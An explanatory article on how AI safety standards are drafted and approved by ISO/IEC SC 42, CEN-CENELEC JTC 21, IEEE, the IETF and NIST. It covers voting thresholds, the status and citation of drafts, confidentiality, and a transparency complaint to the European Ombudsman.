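# Draft and non-consensus documents in AI safety standardisation: how they are made, what status they have and who relies on them

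## Who writes AI safety standards, and what "consensus" means

A technical standard is a document that sets rules or guidance for common and repeated use, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the steps a company follows to check an AI system for hazards. Standards bodies, the organisations that develop and approve such documents, have worked on artificial intelligence since the late 2010s, and many of their texts on AI safety are still drafts. Regulators, auditors and companies use the drafts anyway, along with guidance that government agencies and others write outside standards bodies. The value of any of these texts depends a good deal on who wrote it and who has agreed to it.

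The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share. It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same definition in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). Consensus and approval are separate conditions, so a text can have the agreement of everyone who wrote it and still lack approval.

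Standards are voluntary because the bodies that make them have no power to legislate. NIST points out that most take effect only if organisations find them useful enough to adopt. A standard can gain legal force if a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislator refers to it in a law. The law can make the standard compulsory, or leave it optional and attach a benefit to following it. The EU chose the optional route in the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies first publish a harmonised standard (one that they wrote at the Commission's request to support an EU law). The Commission then checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the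 standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

### The organisations

The main international committee is SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up jointly in 2017. Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and BIS for India. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

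Europe's counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and for electrotechnical standards. The same data sheet gives it 18 published standards and 35 in development. JTC 21 adopts SC 42's work where that suits European needs and writes its own texts where it does not. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. CEN and CENELEC were preparing to adopt it in early 2026, but not as a harmonised standard. That job fell to a home-grown text, EN 18286, on the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which runs the newsletter's secretariat.)

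JTC 21 has been late in delivering its standards. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. It then issued a new request with a new deadline. For much of that time, drafts were the only European texts that a company preparing for the AI Act could work from.

Three other standards bodies come up often. ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute) admits companies and universities directly as members, and its AI work focuses on securing AI systems against attack. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has published standards on the ethics of autonomous systems, including one on transparency. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) writes the protocols of the internet. It has no national members and no formal votes; the chairs of its groups judge whether there is "rough consensus".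 Its AI-related work is mainly about how AI systems interact with the network, for instance how a website signals whether developers may train on its content. ISO lists ETSI and IEEE among SC 42's liaison organisations, which may comment and send experts but have no vote.

NIST, by contrast, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce and publishes guidance on its own authority. Its best-known AI text, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary, and government bodies also draw on it. NIST staff take part in standards committees, but the private sector leads that system and the federal government is one participant among many.

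### What "safety and control" standards cover

The phrase "safety and control" covers work by several committees on preventing harm and keeping people in charge. No standards body has a formal category by that name.

Functional safety is the oldest branch. It concerns the parts of a machine meant to prevent harm, such as an emergency brake. SC 42 approved a project on functional safety and AI in 2020. The project covers AI working inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and engineers' use of AI to design safety functions (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). A further series on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development in July 2026.

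An AI system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can step in and change what it is doing. SC 42 agreed in 2021 to ballot a project on controllability. Human oversight is the task of monitoring and controlling the system, and SC 42's draft ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on how people should do it. Logging is the automatic recording of events so that someone can later reconstruct what the system did. The draft logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes what a system should be able to record and how to structure the records. JTC 21 expects it to support the AI Act's record-keeping rules at least in part. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find harmful behaviour it can produce. Red teaming is a form of testing, for which SC 42 is writing the ISO/IEC 42119 series.

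Some of these subjects may not be ready for standards. In 2024 NIST judged testing, risk management and incident response to be urgent and ready for standardisation, though some of their sub-topics needed more study first. It judged that interpretability (finding out why a model produces what it does) and how to arrange human-AI interaction for good decisions still needed significant foundational work. NIST worried that a standard written before the science can support it might be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. Human oversight is closely related to the topics that needed foundational work, yet both SC 42 and JTC 21 are writing standards on it.

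A draft's number can also come to refer to a different text. In February 2026, prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) had two parts. The first covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July the list had three parts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight, so "prEN 18229-2" now referred to the text on transparency instead of the one on accuracy and robustness.

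### What consensus means

Guide 2 also defines consensus, and CEN and CENELEC share the definition. The IEC reproduces it in its online vocabulary, Electropedia (*consensus*, 2013). Consensus is "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the "concerned interests". The process must also seek to take everyone's views into account and "to reconcile any conflicting arguments". According to a note, consensus need not imply unanimity.

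The definition limits which opposition can prevent consensus. The opposition must last, and under the joint procedural rules, the Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), it must consist of views that people express at minuted meetings and then maintain. It must also concern something substantial and come from an important part of the interests at stake, which a single person seldom is. The definition also requires an attempt to reconcile conflicting views, but the attempt need not succeed.

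A working group can finish a logging standard by consensus even if one expert loudly objects to the timestamp format at every meeting. If the point is minor and no wider interest group shares the objection, the group's leaders can note it in the minutes and carry on.

Suppose the draft is about human oversight, and all the trade unions and consumer organisations involved oppose it because it would let an employer assign one person to watch more systems than anyone could follow. By the plain words of the definition there is no consensus, because a whole interest group has a lasting objection to the substance of the draft. The procedure gives objectors much less protection. The committee's leaders decide case by case what the "concerned interests" are, and they alone judge whether the opposition counts as sustained. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but ISO/IEC state that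 sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the attempt fails, the leaders can record the opposition and continue, and the objectors can appeal. Under the same rules, a liaison organisation's refusal to give its full backing should not be assumed to be sustained opposition. This matters here because ETUC has liaison status in SC 42.

Once a draft goes to a formal ballot, only the count of national votes matters, not sustained opposition, so an interest group that wants to stop a text has to persuade national bodies. In slides from a January 2026 seminar (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), ETUC complained that unions in Europe can vote only through these bodies and do not have 34 experts, one for each CEN-CENELEC member. It also said that their formal right to give an opinion on a draft has "limited teeth". ETUC is an interested party, but liaison organisations have no vote under the international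 rules either.

### Working group and committee

Experts write the text in a working group, which can only make recommendations, and national bodies vote on it as members of the committee above. The same person may take part in both, but the roles are separate. National bodies and liaison organisations appoint the experts, but under the ISO/IEC rules the experts act in a personal capacity and do not speak for whoever appointed them. A national body can therefore vote against text that its own expert helped write. India's national body, BIS, says that registered experts develop the working draft and member countries give their opinion at the later stages, each through a national mirror committee that follows the subject at home.

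Under rules that took effect on 5 October 2026, ISO committees must assign every international project to a working group instead of running it directly (ISO, 2026). ISO will cancel existing projects that don't have a working group by April 2027.

Much of the confusion over "consensus" arises because the word is used at both levels. A working group also operates by consensus, and finishes its working draft when it reaches one. A draft can therefore have "reached consensus" before any country has voted on it. In late 2025 the standards expert Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the logging draft ISO/IEC 24970 had reached consensus and that its ballot would not open for a few more weeks. An insider would understand that the working group had agreed on the draft, but a compliance officer might well think the standard itself had been agreed.

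Officials' participation in drafting can be misleading in the same way. According to the Council of the EU presentation, staff of the Commission's AI Office take part in JTC 21's working groups and assess during drafting whether the drafts meet the Commission's request. This gives the drafters early warning of problems, but it does not commit the Commission to accept the result or replace the votes of the national bodies.

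A smaller group sometimes does the drafting in place of the full working group. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the group was to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them for final comments. A draft produced this way had fewer authors than a reader would expect of a "working group draft".

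### Three kinds of non-consensus document

A non-consensus document is any text that has not passed a standards body's consensus process. The label covers three rather different situations.

One kind of non-consensus document is a draft that nobody has voted on yet. In February 2026 a working group of JTC 21 was still adjusting prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets for AI, after a three-day workshop in Delft. Such a draft shows what the working group currently thinks, but not how much support the text has among the countries that will decide on it.

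Another kind of non-consensus document is a draft that failed to win agreement. In January 2026, prEN 18286 fell short at the enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. ETUC reported that it missed the threshold on both the number of members in favour and the population-weighted count, and that it drew 1,288 comments. More is known about such a draft than about one that has never faced a vote, because the objections are on file. Failure at the enquiry need not be final. By July, Portail Qualité listed EN 18286 as published.

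The remaining kind is text written outside a standards body's process, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST describes the framework's development as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative", and it consulted widely, but the members of a standards body did not vote on the framework. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards is an example of how an agency approves a document. NIST published a draft, received 57 comments and revised the text, which its own Editorial Review Board then approved. Unlike a working draft, the result is finished and citable, but the agency alone decided to issue it.

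## How a working-group draft becomes an approved standard

An agency such as NIST can issue a text on its own authority, but an international standard needs the support of many countries. A draft gains or loses that support in stages, usually over several years.

ISO and IEC set out the stages in Part 1 of their Directives. SC 42 used to work from that document plus separate supplements for ISO, IEC and its parent committee, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced a single edition to replace them all, to be published on 1 July 2026 and take effect on 5 October. The stages below follow the new edition. Ballots that closed before October ran under the old rules, so their details may differ.

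Countries join a committee either as participating members (P-members), which have a duty to vote, or as observers.

| Stage | Document | Who writes it | Who decides | Threshold | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A subgroup of the committee | The committee | Committee decision | None set |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | The proposer | P-members | Two-thirds of those voting, plus experts from at least five P-members (four in small committees) | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
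| Preparatory | Working draft | Working group | Working group | Consensus among the experts | No ballot |
| Committee | Committee draft | Working group | Committee chair | Consensus among the P-members | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard (DIS) | Working group | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
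| Approval | Final draft international standard (FDIS) | Committee secretariat, from the working group's text | All national bodies | Same as for the DIS | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC staff correct errors | No further vote | None | Within 6 weeks |

### From proposal to committee draft

A committee can study a subject as a preliminary work item before anyone commits to developing a standard. ISO/IEC intend this stage for subjects such as emerging technologies that are too immature for the committee to set target dates, and some of these items never become projects.

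A national body, another committee or a liaison organisation with full participation rights can then propose a project. The proposer should supply a first draft if possible, and otherwise an outline. The earliest text of a standard may therefore come from a single country or organisation, before any working group is involved.

A country that votes against a proposal has to give a reason, or its vote does not count. The committee's secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good. Enough of the countries that vote in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer can ask for another four weeks to find more.

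Ballots on starting a project have no minimum turnout. In a committee of 40 P-members, five votes in favour and two against would be enough, provided that all five supporters sent experts. ISO's Technical Management Board considered setting a quorum in June 2026 but decided against it, according to *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), a board bulletin translated by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA). The board thought a quorum could distort the role of abstention, which lets a country stay neutral when it has no experts on a subject or no agreed national position.

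The working group then writes the working draft, and a project leader runs the discussion. The experts cannot widen the project's scope themselves, because that takes a two-thirds vote of the P-members.

The committee draft goes to the countries for comment. ISO/IEC treat this as the main stage for settling technical disagreements, but it does not normally involve a vote. The committee chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus, and if there is doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote may be enough to move it on. The chair can also skip the stage after consulting the working group, though ISO/IEC advise against this where it could compromise consensus or the quality of the document. If the chair skips it, countries vote on the first text they formally receive from the working group.

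### The two ballots

At the enquiry stage, every national body receives the draft international standard and has 12 weeks to vote. National bodies also collect comments from the public in their own countries. DIN, the German body, took comments until 3 November 2026 on a draft on designing schemes for assessing AI systems against requirements, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

To pass, the draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those of observers, to be against. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against it that lack technical comments.

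Suppose a committee with 30 P-members votes on a draft about human oversight, and no observers take part. Nineteen countries vote yes, eight vote no and three abstain. One of the eight opponents sends no technical comments, so its vote is not counted, and neither are the abstentions. That leaves 26 votes. The 19 in favour are 73% of the total, more than the two-thirds required, but the draft fails because the seven against are 27%, more than the quarter allowed.

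The draft would have passed if one more opponent had abstained, leaving six votes against out of 25 (24%), or if two observers had voted yes, making it seven out of 28 (exactly the 25% allowed). When only P-members vote, the limit on opposition already requires 75% support, so the two-thirds test matters only when observers vote in favour and lower the share of votes against.

In June 2026 ISO's board decided that, for joint work between ISO committees, the P-members of all the committees would count towards approval, with one vote per country. Until then, only the lead committee's P-members counted. When an ISO committee and an IEC committee share a working group, each organisation holds its own ballot. If the draft fails in either ballot, the committees try to agree on what to do next. If they cannot agree, each decides for itself.

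A draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication, without a final ballot. If it needs such changes, the chair usually has the revised text registered as a final draft, though one further eight-week enquiry is also possible. A draft that fails can go through another enquiry or return to the committee stage. The committee can also cancel the project or turn the draft into a technical specification, which needs less support.

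The final ballot lasts six weeks and applies the same two tests. The four rounds of voting and commenting (proposal, committee draft, enquiry and final draft) take 38 weeks in total by default. Most of the remaining time is spent on writing and administration. For example, the secretariat may take up to 16 weeks after the enquiry closes to prepare the final text, and ISO or IEC staff may take up to another 12 to send it out. A project has three years to reach the final ballot, or up to four with an extension.

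### Comments and negative votes

A national body cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text. If it finds a draft unacceptable, it has to vote no and give technical reasons. A body that wants a change can still vote yes and attach a comment, but this gives it less leverage than voting no. After a no vote, the committee must make every attempt to resolve the objection, and the vote counts towards the quarter of votes that can defeat the draft.

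A country's reason for objecting may not be clearly technical, for example that a standard on human oversight would be too expensive for its industry. The committee manager then has two weeks to contact its national body. If they cannot agree, the technical management board takes up the matter.

After the enquiry, the working group usually goes through the comments at a meeting and revises the draft. The committee must respond to every comment but does not have to accept any. Within 12 weeks of the vote, the secretariat compiles a report with the result, the chair's decision on how to proceed, and each comment with a response. If two or more P-members object to the chair's decision within eight weeks, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting.

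Suppose a country votes against a logging standard because the draft does not require a system to record which version of a model produced an output, and it proposes a sentence adding that requirement. The working group might add the sentence, add a weaker one, or leave the draft unchanged and explain why. None of these responses changes the country's no vote or the result of the enquiry. If there is a final ballot, the country can vote again on the revised text.

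Once the final draft goes to a vote, it is too late to ask for technical changes. If the draft passes, ISO or IEC will file any comments, including the objections of countries that voted no, for the standard's next review. If it fails, the committee has to reconsider the draft in light of those objections. It can then submit a modified draft, publish a technical specification or cancel the project.

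Much of the commenting now takes place on an online drafting platform. According to JSA, ISO was using it for 2,270 projects in June 2026, or 47% of its active work. Experts can comment there by default while the working group is still writing, so some disputes may be over before any country can vote on them.

### The European, IEEE and IETF routes

CEN and CENELEC have fewer stages. A working group writes the draft, and the committee above it, such as JTC 21, sends it to enquiry. The 34 national members normally have 12 weeks to comment and vote. The working group resolves the comments, and the members then decide on the revised text in an eight-week formal vote. A committee can skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry, an option that became part of the dispute over EN 18286.

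European votes also depend on population. Under CEN and CENELEC's Internal Regulations, at least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and those in favour must represent at least 65% of the population of the countries voting. Abstentions do not count in either calculation. If all 34 members voted, Germany, France and Turkey could defeat a draft that the other 31 supported, because those three countries have about 38% of the population. In an ISO ballot among the same countries, three votes against would be 9% of the votes and the draft would pass easily.

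The timetable can slip by months. *prEN 18282*, a draft from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 on the cybersecurity of AI systems, was due to enter enquiry in August 2025 but did not do so until 7 May 2026. The project listing then forecast publication in January 2027.

At IEEE, a project begins with a Project Authorization Request, which sets out the scope and needs approval from the IEEE Standards Association's board. A working group writes the draft. People with an interest in the subject then sign up for a ballot group, as individuals or, for some projects, on behalf of organisations. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. Too many abstentions also invalidate the ballot.

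In a ballot group of 80 people, 60 would have to respond. If ten of them abstained, 38 votes in favour would be enough, which is less than half the group. The drafters answer the negative comments, then send the changes and any unresolved objections to the whole group, whose members can change their votes. The board gives final approval after checking that the drafters followed the process.

At the IETF, anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which a working group may adopt and revise, mostly on a public mailing list. The IETF holds no formal votes. Instead, the group's chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, and they are supposed to look at whether the group has properly considered each objection rather than how many people hold it. One engineer who points out a real flaw can therefore hold up a draft that a hundred others like, but the group may be able to proceed despite a widely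 held objection if it has already answered it.

After that, the whole IETF community can comment during a last call, which usually lasts two weeks for a working group's draft. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the IETF's area directors, then reviews the draft. Any member can hold it back by registering a "discuss" position, which normally stays in place until the authors have dealt with the problem. Once approved, the draft becomes an RFC, the IETF's name for its published documents. Not every RFC is a standard. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft without the IETF's endorsement.

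### Documents that need less agreement

ISO and IEC also publish several kinds of document that are not full standards. Their covers look similar, but the support behind them varies widely.

A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, just as a standard can. A committee may choose one because the subject is still developing or because a draft standard has failed its ballot. A new TS project needs the same initial support as a new standard, but after the working draft it needs only one ballot. That ballot lasts eight weeks and requires two-thirds of the P-members voting to be in favour, with no separate limit on votes against. The invented draft on human oversight, with 19 valid votes in favour and seven against, failed as a standard but would pass as a TS. The committee could put it to the TS ballot without sending it back through the earlier stages.

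A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need and requires only a simple majority for approval. The committee can write it as a forerunner to a full standard or adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. In the second case, the chair can start the approval ballot without first asking the members whether they want the project. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, is a PAS. A PAS lasts at most six years, after which the committee has to convert it into another type of document or let it lapse.

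Technical reports (TRs) also pass by simple majority, but they may only give information. For instance, a TR can describe how companies test AI systems, but it cannot require or even recommend a particular test, so an auditor cannot check a company against it.

International Workshop Agreements (IWAs) need the least formal approval. Any organisation can register for the workshop, and participants do not need their national body to appoint them. The chair decides when they have reached consensus, using the same definition as a committee, and the text then goes to publication without a national vote. People affected by it have eight weeks to appeal. An IWA, like a PAS, can last at most six years. ISO and IEC permit competing IWAs on the same subject, so the one a company follows may represent only one side of a disagreement.

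### Functional safety and red teaming

AI safety work is often developed as a technical specification (TS), and judging by the rules, there are probably two reasons. The subject is still developing, which is one of the official grounds for choosing a TS. Experts also disagree about it, so a committee that wants to publish soon has reason to prefer the lower approval threshold and shorter procedure.

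Functional safety is a good example of the first reason. Engineers traditionally specify what a safety function should do and then verify that it does so. This is hard with a machine-learning model, which learns its behaviour from data and may respond unexpectedly to situations the data did not cover. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, on guidance for the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, identifies unpredictable behaviour in complex scenarios and the difficulty of validating AI decisions as problems the series should address.

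SC 42 began with a technical report that imposed no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers the properties and risks of AI in safety-related systems and ways to manage them. The TS 22440 series covers the same subject but adds requirements. It began as a single document that combined requirements with guidance, but on 6 May 2024 ISO/IEC deleted that project and registered separate ones for Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance. A third part gives examples of application. DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, says that engineers should use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their equipment.

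A joint group of SC 42 and SC 65A, the IEC subcommittee for functional safety, produces the series, so Part 3 has two official records. The SC 42 record shows that its comment period as a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, while the IEC record gives 10 April. Both list the stage as 30.60. The first number is the stage (20 for the working draft, 30 for the committee draft, 40 for the enquiry and 50 for the final ballot), and the second is the progress within it, with 60 for the close of a vote or comment period. The committee stage is optional for a TS, so the joint group chose to consult the countries before asking for their votes. The next step is the approval ballot in both organisations.

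The guidance on red teaming was at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC registered TS 42119-7, which covers red teaming for any type of AI system, on 15 April 2025. It will define terms, help testers choose objectives and attack methods, and explain how to plan and carry out an assessment in line with ISO/IEC 29119, a series on software testing. In August 2026 DIN still listed it as an "approved work item". The approval covers only the decision to start the project, and countries have not approved any of the text.

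Other parts of the same series are further along. The draft of Part 2, an overview of AI testing, went to an eight-week ballot on 9 June 2025, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). Part 3, on verification and validation, reached the approval stage in February 2026 as DTS 42119-3.2. The ".2" suggests a second ballot, which a TS needs if the committee makes technical changes after the first. ISO/IEC list Part 3 as under publication, so only the final production steps remain.

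Part 8 covers how to assess the quality, including the safety, of generative AI systems that take text prompts and produce text. ISO/IEC also list it as an approved work item and note that a working group has prepared a draft. Part 8 builds on Part 7 and its methods include red teaming, so its drafters may have to revise their text if countries insist on changes to the red-teaming guidance.

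## What a draft may be cited as, and who is allowed to read it

People can still cite a red-teaming guide that no country has approved in a tender, a policy paper or a company's safety report. Standards bodies therefore print notices on drafts to control what people call them. Most also restrict who may read a draft before the enquiry, and in Europe this restriction led to a complaint to the EU's ombudsman.

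### What the notices allow

In the October 2025 text of prEN 18286, the draft on quality management, CEN and CENELEC warned that the document could change without notice and "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". Other bodies print similar warnings, but they differ on how far a reader may rely on a draft.

| Body and document | Wording | What a reader may do | Claims of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
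| CEN and CENELEC, draft European standard | "shall not be referred to as a European Standard" | Review it and comment | Not mentioned |
| ISO, working draft or committee draft | "may not be referred to as an International Standard" | Review it and comment | Not mentioned |
| IEEE, unapproved draft | "must not be utilized for any conformance/compliance purposes" | Help develop the standard; any other use is at the reader's own risk | Forbidden |
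| IETF, Internet-Draft | "inappropriate to use Internet-Drafts as reference material" | Read it, copy it and try it out, but cite it only as "work in progress" | The IETF's process rules tell vendors not to make them |
| NIST, public draft | The words "public draft" and a deadline for comments | Read it, copy it and comment | Not mentioned; the guidance is usually voluntary |

Only IEEE and the IETF directly address claims that a product conforms to a draft, and the IETF does so in its 1996 process rules, which a reader of the draft may never see. The ISO and CEN-CENELEC notices cover only what a draft may be called, so a statement that a product follows a "committee draft" complies with the wording of ISO's notice.

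Some bodies encourage readers to plan around unfinished work. On the cover of enquiry-stage drafts, ISO asks reviewers to consider whether the text could become a standard that national regulations refer to. In its computer-security series, NIST tells federal agencies that they may wish to follow the development of new publications for planning purposes, and that existing requirements apply until those publications are complete.

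The notices bind participants because they have accepted the body's rules. The notices do not stop an outsider who obtains a draft lawfully from reading it, criticising it in print or applying it in her company.

A useful citation of a draft gives its number, stage and date. A company that builds its quality system on the October 2025 text of prEN 18286 can truthfully tell a customer that it used that draft as a guide. If it had claimed at the time to be "certified to EN 18286", the claim would have been false, because no such standard existed. A claim to be "in line with prEN 18286" may be true of one version and false of the next, and without a date the customer can't tell which version the company means. The reshuffling of prEN 18229 also showed that the number alone is not enough.

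Drafts also cite one another. The October 2025 text of prEN 18286 refers to prEN 18228, on risk management, which was itself still a working draft. The reference follows the naming rule, because "prEN" marks prEN 18228 as a draft. But a company reading prEN 18286 could not look up prEN 18228, and the working group could change what the reference meant without changing prEN 18286. The IETF guards against this by having its editors hold back an approved document that depends on an unfinished draft until that draft is ready too.

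### Who may read a draft

Anyone can download an Internet-Draft or a NIST public draft for free. But under CEN and CENELEC's Internal Regulations, which the European Commission quoted in a February 2026 letter, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Experts read them on an online platform with a personal login. Even the Commission has agreed to limit its logins. Five people in one unit of its AI Office and a few colleagues elsewhere can open JTC 21's folders.

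More people can read a draft at the enquiry, when national bodies sell it or show it online for comment. Until then, outsiders have to join the standards work to see it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of an ongoing project to their national standards body, because the projects are confidential. Joining usually costs money, and new members must follow the same confidentiality rules. A campaigner who joins to read a draft on human oversight can argue about it in the working group but cannot publish it.

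Copyright restricts the drafts further. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies. They may keep using their own material if this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. An engineer who contributes a test procedure can therefore keep it in her employer's handbook, but she cannot post the group's whole draft on her website. Copyright does not prevent anyone from describing a draft's requirements in their own words, because it protects wording rather than ideas, but the confidentiality rule does prevent participants from doing so.

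Under a separate rule in the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, participants promise not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is missing from the official minutes. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, leaves out the second half of the code's sentence, which makes the rule look absolute. Some participants read it that way. One source at a non-profit told the group that the rules were so broad that "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee". Others list their JTC 21 membership on LinkedIn and tag their colleagues.

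This makes public discussion of a working draft hard to check. In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission later reported problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with the standards' structure, scope and fit with one another. An outsider could not tell from this whether the human oversight draft was too vague or too detailed, or whether the drafters had since fixed it. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. ISO and IEC have published that standard, so anyone who buys it can check the Commission's judgement.

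Critics of the drafts also cannot show readers the text. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in AI standardisation and concluded that large technology companies were pushing for "light-weight" standards. That may be right, but readers cannot check it against the drafts. Mistakes can also take longer to correct. If a newsletter wrongly reported that the logging draft required companies to keep records for ten years, an expert in the group could not post the page to show the error.

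### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory sent written questions to the European Commission in December 2024. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, confirmed that JTC 21 had minutes and a list of members, but said that data protection and copyright prevented their release to the general public. It advised anyone interested to register with a national body. It also said that the Commission was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it".

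In May 2025 the group turned to the EU's law on public access to documents and requested the experts' affiliations, along with the agendas and minutes of JTC 21's Working Group 2, whose subjects include risk management and quality management. The Commission answered in August that its digital department did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. But the Commission itself says that CEN and CENELEC upload the minutes to the platform, which some of its officials can open. Its position depends on a distinction between being able to view a document and holding it. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of the answer, so nobody tested that distinction in the procedure.

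By then the group had already complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Its complaint of 16 July 2025 asked the Commission to do four things:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- open the minutes and working documents to the public
- improve the balance of interests in the committee

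The model was the Commission's own rules for expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found the January statement about responsibility difficult to reconcile with recent case law, under which harmonised standards form part of EU law and the Commission must monitor their development. She asked 13 questions about the Commission's oversight of the work, the secrecy around it and the balance of interests. She also asked to inspect internal papers, including a list of JTC 21's members with their employers or organisations.

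In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail and check the results. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21's work as observers, without voting or drafting. The Commission still regarded the technical content as a matter for the standards bodies.

The Commission refused access to drafts. It had not yet cited any of the AI standards in the Official Journal, so it did not consider them part of EU law. It therefore concluded that the court ruling that had opened up access to finished standards could not create an overriding public interest in releasing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also said that release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and so considered itself obliged to refuse. It pointed out that anyone could comment at the public enquiry, and that member states and the European Parliament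 could object to a standard later.

The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules as a model. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, the same condition would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose engineers have knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but a weaker one against asking them to disclose their employers, because disclosure would not require anyone to leave.

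### Who sits in JTC 21

Both sides supported their case with figures on the committee's membership, and the figures appear to contradict each other.

| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Searched online for people who said that they took part, and found 143 | 55% from corporations or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| European Commission, January 2025 | Referred to a register of more than 200 experts, without a breakdown | Industry has the majority |
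| European Commission, February 2026 | Cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half |

Corporate Europe Observatory could count only people who made their role public, and it is hard to know which way this biases the result. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their role, while some companies may prefer not to disclose theirs. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, the 78 whom the group traced to corporations and consultancies would be 39% of the total. If the 57 experts it missed all came from business too, the share would be 68%.

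The questionnaire should be more complete because it went to the experts themselves, but the Commission did not report how many answered, and the results can only be read by logging in to the platform. The Commission wrote in the same reply that it held no official statistics on the subject.

Consultants may explain much of the difference. Of the 143 people that Corporate Europe Observatory found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. If the consultants counted as "independents", the corporate share would fall to 38% and everyone else would make up 62%. The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classed them. Some consultants probably are independent, but others may represent clients unknown to the committee.

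A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because one company can have several people in the working groups. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a multinational can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. It identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on the committee. One anonymous expert described seven people from different countries who made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager.

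That anecdote comes from a single unnamed source, but it shows a weakness in the procedure. To judge whether there is consensus, a group's leaders have to know which interests support a text and which oppose it. But participants in JTC 21 meetings hear only each speaker's name and country, and the membership list on the platform gives only the national body that appointed each expert. If seven national bodies each appoint someone from the same company, those colleagues' agreement can look like agreement among seven countries.

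Smaller interests have a place in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads Working Group 2. ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness group since the group began, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund their work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 across all subjects, not just AI. The European Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

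### Confidentiality and its critics

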